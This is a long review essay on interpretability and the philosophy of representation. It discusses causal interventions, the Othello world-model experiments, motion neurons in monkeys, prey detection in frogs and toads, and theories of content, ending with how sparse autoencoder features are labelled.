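Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use causal inference theory to explain what an intervention tested on one set of inputs establishes about others. Their main example is a component that affects whether a model refuses harmful requests. If changing the component changes the refusal rate, we can conclude that it does so under the tested conditions, but not that it will for new kinds of request. They found that about half of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, make the same point about IIA, which supports a match only for the pairs of inputs tested.

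These scores are averages over a particular mixture of prompts. If a swap works on 95% of dollar prompts and 40% of pound prompts, a test with 90% dollar prompts and 10% pound prompts gives a score of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. The score is high even though the swap fails on 60% of pound prompts.

Joshi and colleagues recommend the theory of transportability, which sets out when a causal effect measured in one population will hold in another. For a result about dollars to hold for pounds in the price task, the model must put the directions in the right state when it reads about pounds, and its later layers must then use that state as they do for dollars. Counterfactual simulation checks the first condition, because it copies a state from a pound prompt into a dollar prompt. Checking the second would require swapping states into pound prompts. The test with new bounds checked both conditions,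 because both questions in each swap had the new bounds.

The same distinction explains an odd result in the work of Huang and colleagues. Variables with a higher IIA generally made better predictions, but some in early layers had a high IIA and predicted the model's mistakes poorly. This is probably because the model computes these variables correctly even when it later gets the answer wrong. Similarly, an accurate fuel gauge is a poor predictor of whether the driver will remember to fill up. A component's content should predict the component's own state on new inputs and the effects of changing that state. Failing to predict the model's mistakes is therefore not a good reason to deny that a component has a certain content.

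### When the variable cannot be found

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied the method of Wu and colleagues to carries in addition, using two versions of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training. Probes could read the carries from the hidden states of both versions. But on 64 new pairs of problems, swapping the carry gave exactly the predicted answer only once in the earlier version and eight times in the later one. Since the swaps rarely worked even on problems of the same kind, the method had found no reliable carry variable to test for transfer. Dalton notes that the model might spread the carry over many places, store it non-linearly, or not use carries in the assumed way.

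When a variable works on the original prompts but fails on new ones, we can describe the failure in two ways. Suppose a price of £5 puts the directions in the "below" state although the lower bound is £3. We could say that the directions represent "above the lower bound" and have misrepresented this price. Or we could say that they only ever represented "above the lower bound, for prices in dollars", so this isn't a misrepresentation. If we narrow the content after every failure, we end up with a list of the inputs on which the component worked, and no failure can ever count as a misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues' argument gives us a reason to reject such a list, because the list predicts nothing new, but it doesn't determine how many failures we should accept before we give up a broad content. As with the broken unit in the small network, what the training rewarded might decide this,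 but we can't learn that from swaps.

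## A network trained on Othello moves

In the price task, the prompt contained every quantity needed for the comparison. The record of an Othello game lists only the squares where the players put their pieces, so a reader has to work out the current state of the board to know which moves are legal next. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on such lists without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and then looked for a representation of the board inside the network.

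Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 grid with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black goes first. A player must place a disc so that an unbroken straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over every disc trapped in this way. For example, Black can open at C5, which traps White's disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black.

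The network is a small transformer with eight layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can put a disc. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It can't simply have memorised the games, because when the researchers trained another copy without any games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still 0.02%.

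### Finding the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the hidden state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates never below 20%, compared with 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual worry that a probe this powerful may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. The high error on the untrained network is some evidence against this, but that network may hold the moves in a form that is harder for a probe to use.

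The researchers then edited the board. If the probe read E6 as white, they adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe read it as black:

x_new = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the hidden state, L is the probe's loss when the edited board counts as correct, and α sets the size of the step. One edit was not enough. In an example they describe, the next layer restored the original disc, probably by drawing on information that the edit hadn't reached. They therefore repeated the edit in every later layer.

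They scored the result by comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the hidden state alone. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

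### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes' failure depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe correctly classified 99.6% of squares in the best layer, compared with at most 75% in any layer when the labels were black and white.

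The two labellings differ as soon as the turn passes to the other player. Suppose Black opens at C5 and White replies at C4, which traps the black disc on D4 between C4 and E4.

| Moves so far | Player to move | E5 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| C5, C4 | Black | black, mine | white, yours |

The disc on E5 keeps its colour, but its label changes from "yours" to "mine". White turns over the disc on D4, and its label remains "yours".

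This explains why the linear probes failed. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, am + bt + c. This sum must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, and adding the sums for those two cases gives 2c > 0. Adding the sums for the two white cases gives 2c < 0, so no choice of weights works. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply m and t, which is presumably why it succeeded.

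Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board more simply. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the hidden state at every layer. This averaged 0.10 errors, about as good as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc averaged 0.02 errors. They also found that some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, draw only on every second move, and so collect one player's moves.

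A probe can be highly accurate just because most of the board is easy to guess, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" with a baseline that is given where every disc was placed but ignores all the flips. The probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over this baseline.

### Choosing between the labels

The two labellings predict different results for an interchange intervention, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. Suppose we copy the component for E5 from the run on "C5, C4" into the run on "C5". If the component means "black", nothing should change, because E5 is black in both. If it means "mine", E5 should now count as White's, since White is to move. White's legal moves would then change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C3, C4 and C6. The edits by Nanda and colleagues support "mine", because adding a direction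 that meant "black" would have had the wrong effect whenever White was to move.

The better labelling also suits the task. As Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the rule for a legal move refers only to one's own discs and the opponent's. Black and white are natural labels for someone looking at a board, but the lists of moves don't contain colours, so the network could at most represent "black" as "belonging to whoever moved first".

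Nanda and colleagues see the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Causal abstraction does not prevent this, because the researcher has to choose the high-level variables before testing them. A poor choice can make a real variable look absent or stored in a complicated way. Nanda and colleagues add that the natural choice of variable may not always be clear. For example, a network that calculates gravity might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description seems better because Newton's law uses the square, but that is a judgement about the calculation, and the neuron's value is the same under both descriptions.

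### A board, a set of legal moves, or a pattern in the lists

Even with the right labels, "E5 holds one of my discs" is only one thing the component might represent. It might instead represent something about which moves are legal next, or merely that the list of moves so far resembles other lists with similar continuations. In ordinary games these vary together, because the list determines the board and the board determines the legal moves.

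The boards that no game can reach are good evidence against the last candidate, the description in terms of lists of moves. No list of moves leads to these boards, so that description can't predict what should follow from them. The rules of Othello can, and the network's predictions agreed with the rules. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the interventions as evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation in prediction, but objects to taking them as evidence of a broader understanding of the world.

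Another way to separate boards from lists of moves is to change the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and its variants. In one variant, a player turns over only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the same list of moves can produce different boards in the two games. Directions that a probe learned from one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as directions learned from that other game. Chawla and colleagues also found a place in the middle layers where the network registers which game it is playing. By changing the state there, they could control which rules the network applied to a list of moves that was legal in both games.

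Legality is harder to rule out because it is also easy to read from the network. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no disc, and moves made out of turn. They leave causation to future work.

A better test uses different boards with the same legal moves. Such boards may differ, for instance, by a disc in a distant corner that doesn't affect any available move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained the network to predict the labels from 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and checked which positions the network tended to treat alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their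 transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves. It scored 0.70 at treating different move sequences that lead to the same board alike, no better than a network not trained on Othello.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks learn new tasks as if the legal next moves mattered, not the board. Their other results give more support to the idea that the network represents the board. When they trained the network to say which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network trained from scratch. A list of legal moves wouldn't normally reveal who has more discs, so the network must have kept more information than the list contains. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, which could account for part of the difference in scores.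 And the method measures what a network learns easily when its weights change, not what its hidden state does during a game.

The network's computation may also change as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues expected it to compute the board first and the legal moves afterwards. From about move 30, however, it often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board. This still happened when they required only the squares that make each move legal to be correct. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. The network still used the board at that stage, since editing its representation of the board still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99.

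The training games matter too. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier work by Vafa and others found that a version trained on championship games does not treat identical boards as the same state. It accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. It may be more accurate to describe that network in terms of familiar lists.

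### One board or many local rules

The network can't keep track of the game as a person would, by updating the board after every move, because each update builds on the one before and the network has only eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue that the network relies on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

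One rule they found is roughly that if someone has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is often wrong. When B4 is actually "mine", the network takes more layers to reach the right answer, but it usually does. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make some move legal, and individual neurons in three of the layers detect about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Ablating such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it promotes by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected other moves, so each neuron contributes only a little.

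Later work has made these rules easier to find. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board, to describe when each neuron is active. It also endorses the account that the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. That account is compatible with local rules, since the network may use them to compute the board. A commenter on the heuristics post similarly argues that a short program that checks every square for legal moves becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it, and that the program would be hard to recognise from those checks if they ran in parallel.

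Whether the result can be called one board depends on how its parts fit together. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, note that using a separate probe for every square misses any relation between "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine", and report that the directions share structure. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. This makes it unlikely that the board is peculiar to one network, but similar features could still come from similar collections of rules.

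The rule about A4 also bears on misrepresentation. When the rule misfires, an early layer is in the state that normally means B4 is the opponent's, and later layers correct it. As discussed earlier, correction by a larger system is one of the better reasons to call a state mistaken, and here the correction happens inside the network. But a sceptic could describe the early state as an unfinished calculation, like a running total, rather than a mistake.

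### When a match amounts to representation

Nobody ever connected the network to a board, which raises the question of what could make its states about one. According to one family of theories, a system represents something partly because its internal states are related to each other in the same pattern as the parts of that thing. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls this match a structural correspondence. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" is most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections, so the strength of the connections corresponds to nearness. In some models of navigation, the brain uses these connections to work out the shortest route to a goal.

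The main objection is that such matches are extremely easy to find. If we rotate an Othello board by 180 degrees, each of the four starting discs lands where one of the same colour was, and every legal game becomes another legal game, with F4 in place of C5. The network's states therefore match the rotated board as well as the original. Reflecting the board in either diagonal also works, so there are four equally good matches. A convention about which square each word names picks out one of them, so *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists that convention among the principles that connect the network with the game.

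Chawla and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the names of the squares scrambled. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. The similarity rose to 0.98 after a suitable rotation of the hidden state, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had evidently learned the same structure twice, once for each version.

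Williams agrees that a match alone is not enough and adds two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the internal relations that form the match. This is like Harding's requirement of use, but applied to relations. The second, success relevance, requires the system to do better at its task because the match is close. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

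The second condition is the difficult one for language models. Researchers have found that the hidden states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. But people also use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the model may be relying on a match with patterns of word use, with the match to colours a side effect. Whether the condition is met also depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name capitals, but right if its task was to predict what people write. Williams settles this by appealing to the model's function, which depends on how it was trained. Training on text alone rewards likely words, while later training on human ratings can reward true answers.

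Williams proposes an experiment to decide which match a model uses. A researcher would change the hidden states to fit the real structure more closely, then change them to fit the pattern of word use, and see which improves performance more. This requires cases where the two differ. "Australia", for example, may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. In a similar existing study, researchers pushed a model's states for cities away from their true coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the country each city is in. But they didn't test the pattern of word use, and they scored answers by whether they were true, although the model had been trained only to predict text. Williams concludes that models trained only on text could in principle represent the real world in this way, but that experiments haven't yet settled whether they do.

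The Othello network does well on the first condition. Whether a move is legal depends on how the discs in a line are related, and editing one disc changed the predicted moves as those relations require. There is also a good case that the network meets the second condition, since its predictions succeed because it tracks the position. Random games make it difficult to test the rival explanation, that the network tracks the statistics of move lists, because the position and the rules produce those statistics. Championship games would be a better test, because experts avoid many legal moves.

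Neither condition determines which of the board's four orientations the states represent, because the network would be equally successful under all of them. Also, a program generated the 20 million training games, so there was no physical board. The states are therefore better described as representing a position in the game than the squares of a physical board.

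## Motion cells in monkeys and prey cells in toads

The Othello network has no senses, so nobody could compare its states with a board in front of it. In an animal, researchers can change a cell's activity by stimulating the cell or by changing what the animal sees. If both methods have the same effect on behaviour, that is evidence about what the cell represents as well as what it causes.

### Adding motion with an electrode

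More than 90% of neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), part of the visual cortex, respond more strongly to motion in some directions than in others, and neurons that respond most to the same direction are grouped in columns. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, trained rhesus monkeys to watch a patch of dots on a screen. On each trial, some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest jumped about at random. The monkey kept its eyes on a central point, then looked towards one of two lights to report the direction, and received a drink if it was right. The task is easy when half the dots move together and very hard when only a few percent do.

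The researchers first injected a toxin that killed the neurons in a small part of MT. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction. The damage affected only one half of its visual field, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. But Newsome and colleagues point out that lesions don't show what MT contributes. On an extreme interpretation, MT merely supplies a steady background drive that another area, which contains the signals about direction, needs in order to work.

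Recordings made this less likely. One neuron's activity was enough to tell the two directions apart 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together. The monkey needed 6.1% to do equally well. About three-quarters of the 60 neurons were within a factor of two of the monkey's sensitivity. MT therefore carries enough information for the task, but this doesn't prove that the monkey uses it.

To find out, the researchers passed a weak current into a column of MT neurons while the dots were visible, on a random half of the trials. The dots appeared in the part of the visual field those neurons respond to, and moved in either the column's preferred direction or the opposite one. The monkeys still got a drink only for reporting the dots' actual direction. The current significantly changed their choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, it made them report the preferred direction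 more often.

The size of the effect can be expressed as an amount of motion. Let P be the probability that the monkey reports the preferred direction. A common way to model it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bS + cM)).

Here M is the percentage of dots moving together, counted as negative when they move opposite to the preferred direction. S is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off, and a is any general bias. Turning on the current has the same effect on P as increasing M by b/c. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.77 and c is 0.1. With purely random dots, the monkey reports the preferred direction 50% of the time without the current and 68% of the time with it. To bring its choices back to 50%, the experimenter has to move 0.77/0.1 = 7.7% of the dots the other way. The current was equivalent to 7.7% of the dots moving in the preferred direction at one real site and 20.1% at another.

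The direction of the required eye movement varied from site to site and had no consistent relation to the direction of motion. This is evidence against the possibility that the current triggered an eye movement towards one of the lights without affecting the monkey's judgement of motion. The effect was also local. In one monkey, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart biased its choices in opposite directions. The effect was much weaker or absent when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons cover.

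### Why a match says more than a lesion

Suppose a mechanic pushes a fuel gauge's needle up by a quarter of the dial, and the driver then behaves exactly as if someone had added a quarter of a tank of petrol. We learn much more about the needle from this than from seeing the driver get into trouble without it. A lesion shows how behaviour changes when a component is removed, whereas the stimulation experiment shows that the rest of the system responds to a state of the component as it would to a state of the world. If MT only supplied background drive, a current might have made the monkeys better or worse at the task, but we would have no reason to expect it to act like rightward motion at one site and leftward motion at another.

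A match in a single kind of response could still be misleading, because anything that biased the monkey's final choice would shift the curve. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, therefore gave two monkeys a way to report their confidence. On half of the trials, a third target appeared after the dots disappeared, and choosing it guaranteed a smaller reward. The monkeys chose this safe option most often when the motion was hardest to judge. With the current on, they chose it less often when the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction, as if the evidence had become stronger, and more often when the dots moved the other way. Across 63 sites in MT and a neighbouring area, the shifts in confidence had a correlation of 0.87 with the shifts in choices.

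In control sessions, the researchers added real motion to the display instead of stimulating the brain, and both measures shifted much as they did with stimulation. Unlike the added motion, though, the current also made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to motion. A much stronger current, which probably activated neurons with many different preferences, made the monkeys less accurate and more inclined to take the safe option. They could evidently report that something had made the judgement harder, but they didn't do so with the weak current. Fetsch and colleagues add that nobody knows what the monkeys experienced.

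Reducing the neurons' activity should have the opposite effect. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) made small groups of MT neurons sensitive to light, then used light to silence them. When the light reduced activity by more than about 45%, choices shifted away from the preferred direction by the equivalent of 2.1% of the dots. The effect faded over each session and was largely absent when the dots and the light lasted longer than about a third of a second. Later brain areas seem to have adjusted how they used the signals from MT. A researcher who tested only long periods of suppression could have wrongly concluded that the monkeys didn't use these neurons.

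Even a good match doesn't make the content fully specific. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation experiments, explains that many MT neurons also respond to depth. In one experiment, monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder of dots was rotating. Its front and back surfaces moved in opposite directions. Stimulating a site tuned to near, rightward motion biased the monkeys towards one rotation, while stimulating a site tuned to far, rightward motion biased them towards the other. Describing what such neurons represent as "rightward motion" therefore leaves out depth, which later areas also use. The review also describes neurons whose tuning didn't predict the effects of stimulation. Some neurons in a nearby area respond to both visual and inner-ear signals about the animal's heading, but stimulating them changed only judgements based on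 vision.

The dots could not resolve a further ambiguity. Because the monkeys had to keep their eyes still, rightward motion on the screen always came with motion across the retina, and the current was equivalent to both. An experimenter could separate the two by letting the eyes move, but some ambiguities remain whatever the stimulus.

### What excites a frog's "bug perceivers"

In the best-known example, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from the fibres that connect a frog's eye to its brain. They placed a metal hemisphere in front of the eye and used magnets to move small objects over its inner surface. The fibres fell into four main groups, which responded respectively to lasting contrasts, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming.

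The fibres that detect convex shapes respond best to a small dark object that enters their part of the visual field, stops, and then moves about from time to time. They don't respond to a long straight edge. When Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, these fibres didn't respond. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". They also report that a frog will starve to death among food that doesn't move, and will leap at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm.

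These recordings show what the fibres carry information about, but the researchers didn't stimulate the fibres to see what the frog would do. Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues, who have studied common toads since the 1960s, traced more of the path from eye to tongue. They put a toad in a glass jar, moved strips of cardboard around it and counted how often it turned to catch them. When a strip moved lengthwise, like a worm, the toad turned more often the longer the strip was, up to a limit. It almost never turned when the same strip moved at right angles to its length. The toad responds to lengthwise motion even when the strip moves vertically, so it also treats a millipede climbing a blade of grass as prey.

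T5.2 neurons, in a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum, also distinguish these two kinds of motion. In toads that were free to move, their firing increased shortly before the toad turned or snapped. When the toad was full, this increase didn't occur, although the neurons still responded differently to prey and to other objects. Ewert also found that electrically stimulating the tectum could make a toad turn and snap when there was nothing to catch. The current would have reached other cells too, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of T5.2 neurons. But together the experiments are good evidence that this kind of activity leads to prey-catching.

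### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Philosophers usually simplify this to a single cell that fires when something small, dark and moving is nearby and makes the frog snap at it. Even if we know everything about what causes the cell to fire and what its firing causes, there are still at least three things it could represent, and which one it represents determines when its firing is accurate.

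| What moves past the frog | "Small dark moving thing" | "Fly" | "Food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | true | true | true |
| An edible beetle | true | false | true |
| A poisonous fly | true | true | false |
| A cardboard pellet | true | false | false |

The cell fires and the frog snaps in all four cases. Matching a stimulation to a stimulus doesn't show what the cell represents, because a current that has the same effect as a fly also has the same effect as a pellet. Harding's advice to choose inputs that separate the candidates doesn't help either. The pellet is such an input, and the cell's response to it would rule out "food" if we knew that the response was correct. But we are trying to find out whether the response is correct or a mistake.

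This differs from ordinary ignorance about a mechanism. Daniel Dennett has argued that there is no further fact to discover, because a frog's states aren't specific enough for one of these descriptions to be right and the others wrong. Accepting this doesn't make the frog's snaps harder to predict, but it does make it unclear whether a frog that swallows a pellet has misrepresented anything.

### What the cells are for

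Many philosophers have looked for the missing fact in the cell's function. A heart that has stopped pumping is still supposed to pump, even though nothing in its present behaviour shows this. A widely held view explains this by the heart's history. Hearts exist today because they kept earlier animals alive by pumping blood, and this history sets a standard that a heart can fail to meet.

Present causal facts have trouble supplying such a standard. The broken unit in the small network, for example, made no mistake by the rule that best described it. A function rests on facts about the past, which don't change when the component breaks. Lettvin and colleagues also appeal to purpose when they argue that small spots of light are the wrong stimuli for understanding frogs. They reason that a frog's vision is for finding food and escaping predators, so experimenters should show it things like insects.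 But a theory of content has to say which part of this purpose the cell's signal is about.

Ruth Millikan, who published a theory of this kind in 1984, answers by looking at the signal's consumer, meaning the systems that act on it. In the frog, these systems control the tongue and feed the animal. Snapping at small dark things kept earlier frogs alive only when those things were food. The signal therefore means something like "food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

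Millikan's theory can give a state a content that the animal cannot detect. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures that like the colour red and climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The liking spread because it kept them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that leads them uphill seems to mean that there are no predators there, even if none of the creatures could recognise a predator. Pietroski found it more plausible that the state is about something red. A defender of the theory can accept the odd result, but then knowing the content does little to help us predict which sights will send the creatures up the hill.

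Karen Neander, who discussed Ewert's toads in detail, instead looks at what the cell was selected to respond to. T5.2 cells were selected because responding to a certain combination of size, shape and motion helped toads find food, so Neander takes the content to be that combination. A cardboard strip moving lengthwise has that combination, so a toad that snaps at the strip represents it correctly. If damage made the cell fire at strips moving sideways, the cell would misrepresent them. This fits how biologists explain the toad's behaviour, since size and motion, not nutritional value, predict what it will try to catch.

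The drawback is that a toad could fill its stomach with cardboard without any of these cells misrepresenting anything. Neander can say that the toad's behaviour has failed even though its perception has not. But people who turned to function to explain why the toad is mistaken may feel that the theory leaves no mistake to explain.

Jerry Fodor thought that evolution could not settle this dispute. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were food, so natural selection would have favoured the same cells under either description. Millikan and Neander can agree on the whole history, that the cells responded to small moving things and so got the frogs fed, and still disagree about which step determines the content.

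### Functions that come from learning

Dretske's 1988 theory gives learning the central role. A state first carries information about something. During learning, the state gains control over some movement because it carries that information. From then on, its function is to indicate that thing, and it can misrepresent.

The theory suits the monkeys well. MT neurons respond to the direction of motion even in monkeys that have never seen the two lights. Because this activity indicated which way the dots were moving, training with drinks connected it to looking at one light or the other. When a current makes the neurons fire as they would for rightward motion while the dots move left, the reason to call the result an error lies in why the monkey's brain came to use those neurons in the task, not in an observer's opinion. The theory applies less easily to the frog, whose tendency to snap at small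 moving things owes much to evolution.

Signals are rarely perfect during learning, which makes it harder to say what function the neurons acquired. MT neurons are noisy, and for the example neuron above, the responses to the two directions were indistinguishable when only 0.8% of the dots moved together. If the neurons sometimes fired strongly for the wrong direction during training, we could say that they acquired the function of indicating "rightward motion, or leftward motion on a noisy trial". Dretske can reply that only the rightward cases explain why the monkey earned more drinks by relying on the neurons. This reply is reasonable, but it determines the content by success as well as information, so we again have to ask which condition the success depended on.

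*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a more general worry. Before a state can gain a function through learning, the animal must already have a system that can connect states with movements and keep the connections that work. If that system already counts as representing things, Dretske has explained how it acquires a new representation but not how representation began.

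### A frog without a past

All three theories face a case that Donald Davidson invented in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a perfect physical duplicate of a person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* uses the case to raise the question of whether artificial systems can have content. A frog duplicated this way would have the same cells as the original and snap at the same things, and every recording and stimulation would give the same result. But it would not have inherited its cells from earlier frogs, and it would never have learned anything. On theories that base content on history, its cells represent nothing, and it isn't making a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

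Many people find this hard to believe. A defender of the history-based view can reply that the duplicate's heart isn't *supposed* to pump either, although it does, and that our intuitions come from a world where nothing like this happens. That reply seems too quick to me.

The case is a problem even for people who don't trust their intuitions about swamp creatures. If the two frogs behave identically and only one has states with content, then content adds nothing to the explanation of what either frog does next. Content may still help explain why frogs have such cells and why relying on them usually gets a frog fed.

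Fodor's own theory avoids the problem by leaving history out. In the example from the disjunction problem, both dogs and foxes cause the same state. According to Fodor, that state means *dog* if foxes cause it only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Foxes would then stop causing the state if dogs stopped, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. It concerns what would happen if certain causal links were broken, so the duplicate's states have the same content as the original's, and an experimenter could in principle test for it.

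The theory favours "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's cell. If the cell stopped responding to such things, it would stop responding to flies, but if flies became large and white, it would stop responding to them and still respond to pellets. Fodor accepted this answer. But the cell responds to small dark things only because they cast a certain pattern of light on the retina, and a projector could produce that pattern with no object there. By the same reasoning, the frog seems to represent patterns on its own retina. It is also unclear why the response to foxes should depend on the response to dogs. The natural explanation is that the state means *dog* and the animal has mistaken a fox for one, but Fodor can't use it without assuming what the theory is meant to explain.

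Shea keeps functions but allows them to come from several sources, including natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's survival. The content is whatever condition most directly explains how the system succeeds at the task these processes have stabilised. For the frog, this suggests that the content is food, because an object's being small and dark helps explain the frog's survival only through its connection with being edible. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains, Shea accepts that a duplicate would have no settled content at first. It would acquire some as it interacted with its surroundings, learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure.

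Having several sources creates a new difficulty, because they can disagree. Suppose a laboratory toad gets a mealworm every time it snaps at a cardboard square. A cell that signals food in response to the cardboard is wrong according to its evolutionary history, but may be right according to what the toad has learned, since the signal now leads to food. Shea's theory must either specify which history counts or allow that the content is unsettled while the toad is learning.

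### Does training give networks functions?

Training resembles these processes, since a network's weights have their present values because those values reduced its errors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* observes that theories based only on evolution have trouble with language models, but suggests that on Shea's view the lack of an evolutionary past need not be a decisive obstacle. The paper also asks whether it makes sense to assess what a model represents without specifying a task.

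Wu is more doubtful, and holds that language models perform well but have not clearly gone from representing nothing to representing something. A hidden state may compress patterns in the training data even if what it is about plays no part in why the model uses it. Wu also requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets might not meet this demanding standard either.

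If training does provide functions, networks have the frog's problem too. In Williams's example, Poland's real capital and the city people call its capital coincided throughout training, just as food and small dark moving things did in the frog's pond.

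## Written descriptions of features in language models

Ewert and colleagues spent decades finding out what makes a toad's T5.2 neurons fire and what the toad does next. A language model has far too many components for researchers to study each one this way, so they use other language models for this work. These models write short descriptions, such as "birdwatching", that look like statements of what a component represents. Whether we should read them that way depends on how researchers tested the descriptions.

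### How a feature gets its label

Much of this work starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state h into a weighted sum of directions:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

The directions d₁ to dₙ stay the same for every input, while the weights a₁ to aₙ change. The directions usually far outnumber the numbers in the hidden state, but the autoencoder can use only a few at a time, so nearly all the weights are zero on any one input. Researchers call each direction a feature, and call it active when its weight is above zero. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards only an accurate sum. The directions don't have to make sense to people, so someone has to name them afterwards.

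To describe a feature, researchers run the language model on a large collection of text and find the passages where the feature is most active. A second language model reads a few of these passages and writes a description of what they have in common. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. They also scored each description by having a model predict, from the description alone, how active the neuron would be in other text, then measuring how well the predictions matched the neuron's real activity.

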